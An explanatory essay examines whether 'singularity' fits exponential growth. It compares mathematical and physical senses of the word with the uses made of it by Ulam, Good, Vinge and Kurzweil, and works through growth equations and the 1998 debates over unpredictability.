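# Is "singularity" the right word for exponential growth? The uses of Vinge, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky compared

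## What a singularity is in mathematics and physics, and why an exponential has none

The Singularity is a predicted event or period in which machine intelligence, or technology more broadly, changes human life so much that past experience no longer helps anyone foresee what comes next. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the word this use, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky each adopted it with his own meaning. Kurzweil's meaning depends on exponential growth, which is growth with a constant doubling time. In mathematics, however, a singularity is often a point where a quantity becomes infinite, and an exponentially growing quantity is finite on any date. Mathematicians and physicists use the word in more than one sense, so whether this mismatch matters depends on which sense is meant.

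In mathematics a singularity is a point where a function stops being regular. The function may diverge there, as 1/x does at 0. As x approaches 0 from above, 1/x grows without bound, reaching 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001. A function can also stay finite but lose its smoothness. The function |x|, the distance of x from zero, falls with a slope of −1 until x reaches 0 and rises with a slope of +1 afterwards. It equals 0 at the corner but has no single slope there, and therefore no derivative. The graph of an economy that grew by 2% a year until some New Year's Day and by 20% a year afterwards would have a corner of this sort, although output would remain finite.

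The exponential function e^t has no divergence and no corner. Its value is finite at every t, and its slope equals its value, so its slope and the slope of its slope are finite too.

### Growth that reaches infinity and growth that does not

The contrast is easiest to see in two differential equations, which give the growth rate of a quantity x in terms of its current size. In dx/dt = x, the growth rate is proportional to the size. In dx/dt = x², it is proportional to the square of the size, so a quantity ten times larger grows a hundred times faster. If x = 1 at t = 0, the solution to the first equation is e^t and the solution to the second is 1/(1 − t).

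The reciprocal, 1/x, shows where that second solution comes from. When x grows at the speed x², 1/x falls at a constant speed of 1. It starts at 1, so it reaches zero at t = 1, and x grows without bound as t approaches that date. This is hyperbolic growth, and the date is a finite-time singularity. Textbooks use this example. According to SOWISO's online course *Ordinary differential equations*, the solution "explodes" as t approaches 1 and can't be continued past that point, although it extends indefinitely into the past.

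The table below compares the two, with a double exponential between them, which is a quantity whose exponent itself grows exponentially. The one used here is e^(e^t − 1), which also starts at 1.

| t | Exponential, e^t | Double exponential, e^(e^t − 1) | Hyperbolic, 1/(1 − t) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 4.30 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 5.43 | 100 |
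| 1 | 2.72 | 5.57 | no value |
| 2 | 7.39 | 595 | no value |

At t = 0.5 an observer with slightly noisy measurements would struggle to tell the columns apart. By t = 0.99 the hyperbola is about 37 times higher than the exponential, and at t = 1 it has no value, while the other two curves continue smoothly. At t = 10 the double exponential has 9,566 digits, but it is still finite. The same is true at t = 100 or t = 1,000, because e^t is finite and so e raised to that power is finite too.

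Doubling times show why. The exponential takes about 0.69 units of time to double, whether from 1 to 2 or from a billion to two billion. The hyperbola takes 1/2 for its first doubling, 1/4 for the next, then 1/8, and these intervals add up to exactly 1, so it doubles infinitely many times within one unit of time. The double exponential's intervals also shrink, to 0.53, 0.34, 0.26 and so on, but so slowly that their sum grows without limit, and the quantity stays finite at every time.

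In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote that a literal singularity needs a doubling time that keeps getting smaller and eventually goes to zero. He added that ordinary faster-than-exponential growth is not enough. More precisely, the doubling time has to reach zero by a finite date. The doubling time of a double exponential also goes to zero, but only in the limit of infinite time, so it has no singularity.

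Whether and when a quantity blows up, meaning that it becomes infinite at a finite time, can depend on its starting point as well as on its growth rule. *Blow-up* (2026), a set of NYU course notes on differential equations, starts the rule dx/dt = x² from 1/3 instead of 1, which moves the blow-up from t = 1 to t = 3. One of its exercises uses the rule dx/dt = x² − x, in which the −x term pulls the quantity down while the x² term pushes it up. A quantity that starts above 1 blows up under this rule, while one that starts between 0 and 1 shrinks towards zero. An exponential never blows up, whatever its starting point, because its rule is linear (the speed of growth is a fixed multiple of the size), and linear equations do not permit blow-up.

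The NYU notes also explain what an infinite answer means when x stands for something real, such as a population. A physical quantity cannot become infinite, so the blow-up is a sign that the equation stops being an accurate model at some time before the date of divergence, and the formula is no guide to what happens after that. The notes give the example of 1/(3 − t), which equals −1 at t = 4. That value makes no sense as a continuation of a quantity that was positive and rising until t = 3.

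A finite-time singularity in the mathematics can correspond to a dull outcome in the world. For example, an idealised bouncing ball loses the same fraction of its energy at each bounce, so each bounce is shorter than the last by a fixed ratio, and the ball bounces infinitely many times in a finite time. The frequency of bouncing diverges, and then the ball lies still on the floor.

The exponential does have a singularity in one technical sense, which could be used to defend Kurzweil's use of the word. In complex analysis, the study of functions of numbers with a real and an imaginary part, an essential singularity is a point near which a function neither settles on a value nor simply goes to infinity. However close one stays to that point, the function comes arbitrarily close to every value. To study what a function f(z) does at infinity, mathematicians look at f(1/z) near zero. By that test,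 e^z has an essential singularity at infinity, as NPTEL's *Zeros, Singularities, Residues* states in its list of examples. Along the positive real axis e^z grows without limit, along the negative real axis it falls towards zero, and along the imaginary axis it repeatedly traces a circle of radius 1.

The exponential function's essential singularity at infinity does little to justify the word "singularity" for exponential growth, because infinity is not a date. The property also doesn't indicate explosive growth. The function sin z has it too, and a theorem in course notes from Georgia Tech implies that every function that is complex-differentiable over the whole complex plane has it, except polynomials (including constants).

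### The black hole and its two metaphors

The best-known singularities in physics are those inside black holes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) describes a spacetime singularity as a breakdown in the geometry of spacetime or in some other basic structure of it. Popular accounts describe it as a point of infinite density at the centre of the black hole. That is adequate for most purposes, but specialists are wary of it, because if the geometry has broken down there is no well-defined "place" for the singularity to occupy. Their most widely accepted criterion is that a spacetime is singular if it contains a path that ends after a finite length and cannot be extended. A traveller along that path would, in the encyclopedia's phrase, "run out of world". Often some measure of the curvature, the strength of the gravitational field, grows without bound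 along the way. Many physicists conclude that general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is failing as a description there, which is the same conclusion NYU's students draw about x². Others think that singularities may be a real and new kind of physical phenomenon.

The event horizon is the boundary around the region from which nothing, including light, can escape, so no signal from inside ever reaches an outside observer. Nothing physical is infinite there, so the horizon is not a singularity. According to LibreTexts, an online physics textbook, an observer falling freely with the collapsing matter feels no gravitational field and passes through the horizon in a finite time. Some coordinate systems produce an infinite term at the horizon, but a change of coordinates removes it. The sudden jump in longitude at the North Pole is similarly caused by the coordinate system.

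Physicists cannot simply derive the horizon from the singularity, or the singularity from the horizon. Roger Penrose's 1965 theorem, famous as the proof that black holes contain singularities, establishes that certain paths come to an end, but it does not involve horizons. To connect the two, Penrose had to add a conjecture called cosmic censorship. One form of it holds that under physically reasonable conditions a horizon always forms and hides the singularity from view.

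Writers about the future have borrowed both the singularity and the event horizon as metaphors, and often treat them as the same thing. In *The Singularity*, an essay for the Long Now Foundation, Brand (1999) traced the metaphor to astrophysics and quoted Stephen Hawking as saying that the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down at a singularity. A few paragraphs later, Brand placed the unknowable future "beyond the imagined event horizon". Felten traced the word to mathematics, where it refers to growth rates that go to infinity, but he also described the idea as a "cultural event horizon".

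A forecaster who compares the coming change to a singularity is claiming that our theories fail there for everybody, including the people who live through it. Comparing it to an event horizon implies that people on the near side cannot see across, while those who cross may notice nothing special at the moment of crossing. But a black hole's horizon mainly limits observation, not prediction. A physicist who stays outside can calculate what will happen to a probe for some time after it falls in, although no signal it sends from inside will ever arrive. The singularity is therefore the closer match as a metaphor for the limit of prediction.

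### Ulam's report and Good's explosion

Later authors build on two short texts, neither of which contains an equation. The earlier one is a passage from *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memoir that Stanislaw Ulam wrote for the American Mathematical Society after his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, died in 1957. Ulam recalls a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes in human life, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

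A great deal of later writing relies on that one sentence, but it is weak evidence. The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, since he put no quotation marks around it, although he used them for another of von Neumann's remarks just before. In a letter of 30 December, Ulam (1957) also told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that he had written the first draft of the memoir "in haste" to meet a deadline, though he expected to have time for changes before publication.

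It is hard to know how technically to take the phrase "essential singularity". Both men knew what the term means in complex analysis, but the sentence contains no quantity that could have such a singularity. A paragraph later, Ulam described von Neumann's habit of making ironical comments on history in a mathematician's language, and the remark may simply be an example. On the same page, he wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of the past shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation", another term from complex analysis. Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it is already known, and a singularity is the sort of place where it can fail. Together, the two remarks suggest that von Neumann had in mind a limit to extrapolation rather than an infinite quantity, but Ulam did not connect them, and this is a guess. The sentence about the singularity does not mention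 intelligent machines. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, noticed this when he quoted it, and took von Neumann to be thinking of normal progress.

The idea of these machines comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician. In a lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) argued that a sufficiently good machine could be put to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. The most often quoted version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would then unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence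 far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

Good did not call this a singularity, but he did touch on the limits of prediction. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and he asked in his abstract, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Vinge quoted Good's passage alongside Ulam's sentence, and Yudkowsky later opened his paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with the same passage.

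Good argued that machines would design better machines, but he did not estimate how much better each would be than the last, or how long each redesign would take. Suppose each generation doubles the ability of the one before. If every redesign takes a year, growth is exponential. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into two years, and the growth has a finite-time singularity. Good's premises are compatible with either schedule, and also with gains that shrink each generation until progress levels off far above the human range.

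## Vinge: the point where our models of the future fail

Vernor Vinge drew on both of his jobs to argue for the word "singularity". According to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, he had published science fiction since 1965 and taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000, when he left to write full-time. He took the word from mathematics and physics, and much of his evidence that prediction was about to fail came from the troubles of science-fiction writers.

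In an interview that David Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024), Vinge recalled using the word "singularity" on a panel at an AI conference at Carnegie Mellon University in 1982. He first used it in print in January 1983, in an opinion column for the magazine *Omni*, where he compared the coming change to a black hole. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

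Ten years later Vinge set out the full argument in an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He argued that people would soon cause the singularity by using technology to create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and he listed four ways this could happen. Computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large networks could "wake up" together with their users, interfaces could tie people so closely to computers that the combination counts as superhuman, or biologists could improve the human intellect. The first three depend on better hardware, which had been improving steadily for decades. On that basis he said he would be surprised if such entities appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

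Vinge next argues that progress speeds up once the new intelligence drives it. Natural selection tests each design in the real world, at the speed of real lives and deaths. People can run simulations in their heads, which he thought lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations faster than brains do should bring another such jump. They could also create still more intelligent successors, "on a still-shorter time scale".

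Prediction fails only then. Vinge called the event a singularity because at that point "our old models must be discarded" and a new reality takes over. He wrote that science-fiction writers who extrapolate carefully had begun to feel an opaque wall across the future. They could once place the unknowable millions of years away, in an age of galactic empires, but now even interplanetary empires seemed to lie beyond the wall. In a later version of the essay, Vinge added that writers have tricks for denying that superhuman machines are possible or for keeping them at a safe distance from the plot.

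This is suggestive, but a novelist needs to know much more about the future than a forecaster does. To write a novel about superhuman minds, an author has to know their motives and how they talk to each other. A forecaster might only need to know whether those minds will leave people alive. So useful prediction could still be possible even if the writers' wall is real.

### Superhuman intelligence as the essence

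Vinge took von Neumann's remark to be about normal progress, but for Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he wrote, we would get a glut of technical riches and never properly absorb them.

Vinge reasons that human minds would become the bottleneck. If nobody can automate the design work needed to keep improving hardware, its progress levels off, bringing a golden age but also an end of progress. He made a similar point in 1998 about nanotechnology, the construction of machines and materials molecule by molecule. He agreed with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that nanotechnology would not lead to a singularity without superintelligence, because the tools and design problems would become so complex that progress as a whole would level off. By 2008 he was describing von Neumann's version of the singularity as dependent on his own. He told Orban that if nobody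 makes or becomes anything smarter than humans, progress too fast for people to understand probably won't happen either.

Faster thinking isn't enough for Vinge either. In the 1993 essay he distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog. A fast human-level mind could speed up progress enormously, but the results might still make sense to us. Vinge thought the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind.

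Vinge even sketched a world in which computers become exponentially more powerful for years and no Singularity comes. He based it on a supposed law, Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, under which the maximum effectiveness of a software system is proportional to the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) Each doubling of the hardware would add the same fixed amount to what software can do, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear growth in software. A millionfold improvement in hardware would bring only twice the gain of a thousandfold one. Vinge did not claim that the law is true, and he admitted that he had given no quantitative meaning to "effectiveness".

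In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) describes how a world without the Singularity might look. Software projects fail more and more spectacularly, demand for better chips falls, and Moore's law ends although there may be no physical barrier in sight. In 2040, nerds in old-folks homes wander around asking where the Singularity is. Vinge therefore doesn't equate the Singularity with exponential growth in computing power, and he doesn't think such growth is sure to produce one.

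### Vinge's own defence of the word

Vinge (2005) addressed the choice of word in slides for a conference called Accelerating Change. He asked what the killer app would be if computation kept improving exponentially for another few decades. His answer was creativity and intellect that surpass those of present-day humans. He uses "Singularity" for the transition to such abilities, not for the exponential growth that leads up to it.

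He then explained the name. By analogy with mathematics, the singularity is "a place where some regularity property is lost" and "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". By analogy with physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is intrinsically less knowable or predictable than what came before. He also called it the apocalyptic endpoint of radical optimism, adding a smiley.

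The mathematical part of this is correct, since the graph of |x| has a singularity at its corner at zero, where the function stays finite. Saying that Vinge misused the word because nothing in his account diverges defines it too narrowly.

This is still only an analogy. A mathematician who says that regularity is lost has to say which function and which property, and Vinge named neither. The best clue to what he meant is the list of precedents he went on to consider, which runs from the printing press, agriculture and fire, through the incomprehensibly rapid progress in Ulam's recollection and the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom, to the beginning of life on Earth. He thought the rise of humankind was perhaps the closest. This suggests that the lost regularity may be that the cleverest minds have been human for all of recorded history. Forecasts of politics, markets or wars rely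 on this, usually as an unstated assumption.

Vinge had been denying for years that by "singularity" he meant something becoming infinite. In 1998 he told three critics that he had never meant this. He told the writer Damien Broderick that he took the metaphor from general relativity, and that the idea behind it was a place where a smooth, simple model fails and "some more complicated description is necessary". Peter McCluskey worried that the word's mathematical connotations encourage apocalyptic thinking. Vinge conceded that the suggestion of something going infinite was probably the term's greatest weakness. He liked McCluskey's alternative, "the transcendence", but thought its religious associations might also be a weakness.

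The third critic, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, objected that a simple resistive term removes any singularity. This is mathematically reasonable. Under the rule dx/dt = x², a quantity that starts at 1 reaches infinity in a finite time, but with a small drag term, as in dx/dt = x² − 0.001x³, it levels off at 1,000. Our models of the future would still fail, however, if machines levelled off at a thousand times human ability. Vinge could therefore accept that nothing becomes infinite and still keep his whole claim.

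The 1993 essay describes the change as "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", which fits badly with all this. An exponential has no singular point at any finite date, so if Vinge meant the phrase as a definition, he chose the wrong curve. It also fits poorly with his remark about still-shorter time scales. If each generation of machines improves on the last by the same factor and takes less and less time to build, growth is faster than exponential, but it need not reach a singularity in finite time. Suppose the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. Ten generations then take about 2.9 years and a thousand take 7.5, and the total has no upper limit. This is roughly double exponential growth. For ability to become infinite at a finite date, the intervals have to shrink more quickly, for example by halving each time.

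Still, the 1993 essay and the 2005 slides use the word in the same sense. Immediately after mentioning the "exponential runaway", Vinge said it was fair to call the event a singularity because the old models fail, not because of the shape of the curve. He probably used "exponential" in its everyday sense of very fast. He also knew about literal singularities, since the reading list at the end of the 2005 slides includes a paper by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette on finite-time singularities in population and economic data. Vinge commented that it comes upon strangeness in the near future "from a very different direction".

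### Moravec's objection

The roboticist Hans Moravec objected to the word "singularity" when he met Vinge at the 1982 conference. As Vinge told the story to Orban, Moravec agreed with everything Vinge had said except the name. Moravec thought the transition would be smooth and intelligible for those who took part in it. "I intend to ride that curve," he said, and he expected to understand clearly what was going on.

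Vinge came to accept much of this. On 19 September 1998, in the mailing-list exchange between Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he agreed that a person who becomes greater than human would more properly see the singularity as a horizon. He went further in the 2008 interview, saying that he might be right that things smarter than us are beyond our understanding, but that this "may be a moot point if, as we go there, we become smarter ourselves".

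This concession makes the Singularity relative to an observer, because whether a model of the future fails depends on whose model it is. The function 1/(1 − t), by contrast, diverges at t = 1 no matter who does the calculation. Someone who stays as intelligent as people are now would run into Vinge's wall, while someone whose mind improved along with the technology might never notice one. A black hole's horizon, which a traveller can cross without noticing, is a better physical analogy for this than its singularity. Vinge's concession also covers only the people who take part in the change. He told Orban that he found it unsettling to imagine one segment of society absorbing immense changes and moving away from the rest.

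Michael Lorrey, another participant in the 1998 exchange, took the idea to its extreme, arguing that a singularity is just the horizon of a person's vision of the future, so it always lies ahead and nobody will ever reach it. Vinge could not go that far, because he had given dates. He had treated the creation of superhuman intelligence and the failure of prediction as the same thing. One way to resolve this is to separate them, since the first happens at some date or never, and only the second varies from one observer to another.

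The date of the Singularity depends on what counts as superhuman. Vinge recalled that someone in the audience at AAAI-82, presumably the same conference, thought one gentle version of it had happened centuries ago. In 1998, Damien Sullivan similarly argued that companies are already superintelligences of a sort, held together by language, money, writing and law, because no single person is said to fully understand a Boeing 747.

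Vinge kept the word "singularity" anyway, because "horizon" sounded to him too much like the technological horizons of the past, which the flexibility of the human mind could accommodate. He expected this change to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human. "Horizon" also suggests that the same person makes the whole journey. Vinge compared the change to a four-celled embryo developing into a child. He wrote that one could call the child an enhanced embryo, but the change is so large that the horizon metaphor didn't seem appropriate.

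The embryo comparison is Vinge's best answer to Moravec, who assumed he would still be there at the end to find the change smooth. If the being at the end has as little in common with Moravec as a child has with an embryo, it's not clear that anyone has lived through the whole change. But this answer requires a very large or very fast change, and it does not restore the wall at which our models fail. Vinge allowed in the same post that augmented participants might handle the change without difficulty.

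### The 1998 dispute over unpredictability

Vinge's critics in 1998 were responding to a much stronger claim. He had told *Wired* in 1995, in an interview preserved in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, that the singularity got its name because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open discussion followed on the email list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for radical technological progress. Vinge noticed that people had previously mostly doubted that anyone could make a machine with a human-equivalent mind, but these critics most often attacked the claim of unknowability.

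Hanson disputed the analogy with animals. He argued that goldfish don't understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, not because they rank below us on a single scale of intelligence. People have general language and can reason about minds in the abstract, so they should be able to grasp the general nature of minds much more capable than their own, though perhaps slowly.

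Hal Finney argued that even insects do better than the analogy implies. A butterfly knows nothing of human society, but it avoids large animals. Its crude model of us is partly right, since some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice, ants and roaches have thrived alongside humans for similar reasons. Finney concluded that people might be able to predict the aspects of superhuman behaviour that their own concepts can capture, but would miss the rest.

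Bostrom pointed out that if we can know nothing about the world after the singularity, we have no reason to try to steer towards a good outcome. He thought some things were predictable, for example that a superintelligence would colonise space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought its makers should be able to influence its values, which would determine a great deal about the world it produced. The physicist Michael Nielsen noted that prediction requires only a reason to think some futures more probable than others, not certainty. Physics and computer science already make some futures very unlikely, such as one in which a machine, however clever, sends signals faster than light. Nielsen admitted that limits of this sort were arguably not so interesting, and he wasn't sure how much anyone could say about social, political and economic institutions, which are what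 most people would want to know about.

Vinge retreated to two claims: that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that it would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He still found this mild form very credible. He had no decisive argument for the strong form, only an intuition that he continued to hold. He had also come to see more plausibility in a picture close to Hanson's, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind is no greater than a human's but draws on far better unconscious faculties. Such a creature would be a lot like a person with extraordinarily good intuition, which Vinge found fairly imaginable.

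Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke fans who discouraged analysis of the world after the Singularity. Vinge answered that he liked to speculate about superhumans himself, and that if the transition is slow, it is "a matter of life and death that we do so".

This mostly satisfied Hanson on knowability, and in *Singularity* (Hanson, 1998) he disputed the timing instead. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might be very hard for us to envision after another billion years of progress. Vinge was suggesting that a change of that size would probably take just a few years, and Hanson saw no analysis to support this. He read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved, and gave two counterexamples. Progress had accelerated greatly over the last hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become much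 faster over the last century without much increase in the rate of progress. These are good objections to the argument from simulation speed. They are less relevant to strong superhumanity, which is supposed to be a difference in kind, but Vinge offered even less analysis of that.

In the exchange with Finney and colleagues, Hanson gave up on 16 September, after Vinge had restated his two claims, and wrote that Vinge seemed to use "singularity" to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson added that Vinge's opinions about how soon and how fast this would happen were not part of the concept.

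Hanson's summary leaves out the claim that the changes will be harder to understand than earlier ones. But he was right that little remained, and Vinge's retreat also weakens the case for the word "singularity". A function either has a derivative at a point or it doesn't, whereas understanding comes in degrees. A "completely unknowable" future would justify a term for a sharp break, but Vinge couldn't defend that claim. He could easily defend the claim that the future will be less understandable than before, but a farmer in 1700 could have said the same about the coming industrial age. Only the word "qualitatively" separates Vinge's claim from the farmer's, and his main support for it was the analogy with animals that Hanson and Finney had disputed.

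In the 2007 talk Vinge went beyond the mild form, saying that events after the Singularity are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm", which almost by definition makes long-term thinking impractical. This is hard to reconcile with treating speculation as a matter of life and death, unless the speculation is mainly about the approach to the Singularity rather than the world after it. His practical advice does concern the approach. In the 2005 slides he favoured work on intelligence amplification, the use of technology to make people smarter, partly because it might allow researchers to keep up as events move towards the runaway. If it worked, those researchers would be in the position Moravec had expected to be in, and the transition might look smooth to them.

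## Kurzweil: finite growth fast enough to transform human life

Ray Kurzweil expects people to make the journey that Moravec described, merging with their machines as the machines improve. He thinks those who merge will be able to follow the change, and that it will look like a break only to those who don't. Whereas Vinge argued from the nature of superhuman minds, Kurzweil argues from growth curves, which he says never reach infinity.

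### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) wrote in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that each stage of an evolutionary process supplies the tools that create the next. For example, engineers use today's computers to design better ones, then use those to design the following generation. Progress therefore speeds up, and he holds that its speed grows exponentially. He regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution, whose first steps took billions of years and whose later ones took much less time.

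Kurzweil accepts that no single technology improves exponentially for ever. A paradigm, his term for a particular method such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off as it nears its limits, which gives an S-shaped curve. But he argues that a new paradigm then takes over, so the successive S-curves join into a continuing exponential. Computing had already passed from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these, and he expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

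Whether successive S-curves join into an exponential depends partly on how quickly each new paradigm arrives. Suppose each paradigm makes computing a thousand times cheaper before it levels off. If a new one takes over every twenty years, the joined curve is roughly exponential. If each takes twice as long to arrive as the one before, growth slows down even though new paradigms keep coming. In one field, computing, four successors arrived soon enough to keep growth roughly exponential. Kurzweil's law extends that record to technology in general.

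Kurzweil adds that the rate of exponential growth itself grows. As computing becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it, so it improves faster. He plotted how much computing speed a thousand dollars bought, using 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale an exponential is a straight line, but his points curved upwards. The doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year by the time he wrote.

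Kurzweil accompanies the data with a small mathematical model. Computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, W, and W grows at a speed proportional to V. W therefore grows at a speed proportional to itself, so it grows exponentially. Kurzweil then lets spending on computation grow exponentially too, so that W grows at a speed proportional to W multiplied by e^(gt), where g is the growth rate of spending. The solution is a double exponential. (The solution he printed grows more slowly, because its exponent grows only with t², but the formula he fitted to the data is a double exponential.) Spending rises on a fixed schedule regardless of computing power, so the equation is still linear and its solution is finite on every date.

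### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil estimates that the overall rate of technical progress, which he measures by how quickly paradigms replace one another, doubles every decade. From this he derives his best-known figure, that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate.

The total comes to about 20,000 years if each decade is counted at the rate it reaches by its end. The first decade, at twice the rate of 2000, yields 20 years of progress. The second yields 40, the third 80, and the tenth, at 1,024 times the original rate, yields 10,240, for a total of 20,460. The same method reproduces two other figures that Kurzweil (2005) gave in *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*. He put the twentieth century at about 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000, and he expected a century's worth in the first 25 years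 of the new century, which is 20 plus 40 plus half of 80. If the rate rises smoothly instead of in steps, the century's total is about 14,800 years, so 20,000 is the right order of magnitude.

Kurzweil wrote in the chapter that we would make another 20 years of progress in 14 years, and then the same again in seven. This could mislead a reader about the shape of the curve, because if the intervals kept halving, progress would reach a finite-time singularity in 2028. A rate that doubles every decade instead gives intervals of about 12.6, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, which shrink more and more slowly, and their sum has no upper limit.

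Kurzweil's unit of progress is harder to defend than his arithmetic. To show the acceleration, he charts the time between milestones such as writing, printing and the personal computer, so the result depends on which milestones are chosen. In *The Six Epochs*, he answers that fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, show the same smooth acceleration. That makes it unlikely that he picked the events to suit his curve, but all fifteen compilers may have remembered recent events better than distant ones.

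### A period in which growth looks vertical

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil defined the Singularity as technological change so rapid and profound that it represents "a rupture in the fabric of human history". *The Six Epochs* defines it as "a future period" in which change is so fast, and its impact so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. Neither definition requires any quantity to become infinite, and the second describes a period rather than a point on a curve.

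Kurzweil wrote that before the middle of the century growth rates will be so steep that they "appear essentially vertical", although mathematically they will "still be finite". He added that they will look this way to "unenhanced biological humanity".

This position is strong because it focuses on how growth affects people, who can lose track of events long before anything becomes infinite. Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. A calendar year would be like a millennium for them, and they would use some of it to make themselves more intelligent still. Once they think a million times faster, an hour brings a century of progress. A million hours is about 114 years, so the speed alone accounts for the century. Someone living at the ordinary pace would miss several lifetimes of research during one working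 day. However, the example counts only thinking time, and experiments and factories do not run a million times faster just because the scientists think faster.

The chapter also gives Kurzweil's history of the word. He says "singularity" was an English word for a unique event before mathematicians adopted it for a value beyond any finite limit. Astrophysicists then applied it to the centre of a black hole, and von Neumann, Good and Vinge applied the idea to human history. Kurzweil reads von Neumann's remark as saying that progress is exponential, but Ulam, who reported the remark, mentions only acceleration and doesn't specify the shape of the curve.

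This history leaves out the other mathematical sense of "singularity", a loss of regularity, which Vinge used in the same year to defend the word. That sense wouldn't have helped Kurzweil, who wrote that from a mathematical perspective there is "no discontinuity, no rupture".

Kurzweil instead defended the word by comparing his use of it with that of physicists. In the book's *Epilogue* (2005), he repeated that the Singularity doesn't reach infinite levels of anything, and he estimated that the universe can support only about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second. But he argued that quantum mechanics also rules out infinite density in a black hole. He concluded that physicists, too, use "singularity" for unimaginably large finite values, and that his own use of the word is "no less appropriate" than theirs.

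Many physicists take a black hole's singularity to mark the place where general relativity fails, but Kurzweil's growth equations don't fail in 2045 or in any other year, which weakens his comparison between the two. He also suggested that a civilisation able to colonise other universes could eventually exceed any finite level of intelligence, and said that singularities in mathematical functions do exactly this. But an ordinary exponential also exceeds any finite level, given unlimited time.

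Kurzweil's comparison to an event horizon is easier to defend, and in his 2006 *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* he based the whole metaphor on it. He makes a weaker claim for the horizon than Vinge did for his wall. In *The Six Epochs* he said that looking beyond it was difficult, "although not impossible", and he thought that people's powers of abstraction let them make meaningful statements about life on the other side.

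### How he arrives at 2045

Kurzweil gets the date 2045 by comparing the output of computer factories with the capacity of human brains. His curves show no break in that year. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, it reaches about 23 times its 2000 level in 2045 and about 1,000 times in 2100. In 2001 he fitted a double exponential to computing, which gives a doubling time of about 14 months in 2000, eight months in 2045 and four months in 2100.

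AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a page by a research group that studies forecasts of AI, reconstructs Kurzweil's calculation from his 2005 book. He puts the capacity of all living human brains at about 10²⁶ calculations per second. He predicts that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world will spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, a billion times a thousand dollars. Each year's new computers will then roughly equal all human brains together. He does not call this the Singularity, because he thinks it does not yet expand our intelligence profoundly enough. He places the Singularity in the mid-2040s, when he expects a thousand dollars to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, so that each year's new computers will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

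AI Impacts objected that it is unclear why this level should transform human life when the level of the early 2030s would not. A billion might make sense as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should already have happened. Kurzweil's partial answer is that the exact number hardly matters when growth is so fast. On his figures, capacity rises a billionfold in about a dozen years, so a threshold of a million instead of a billion would bring the date forward by only about four years. But a threshold of one would bring it forward by the full dozen, so choosing between the 2030s and the 2040s means judging how much extra intelligence counts as profound.

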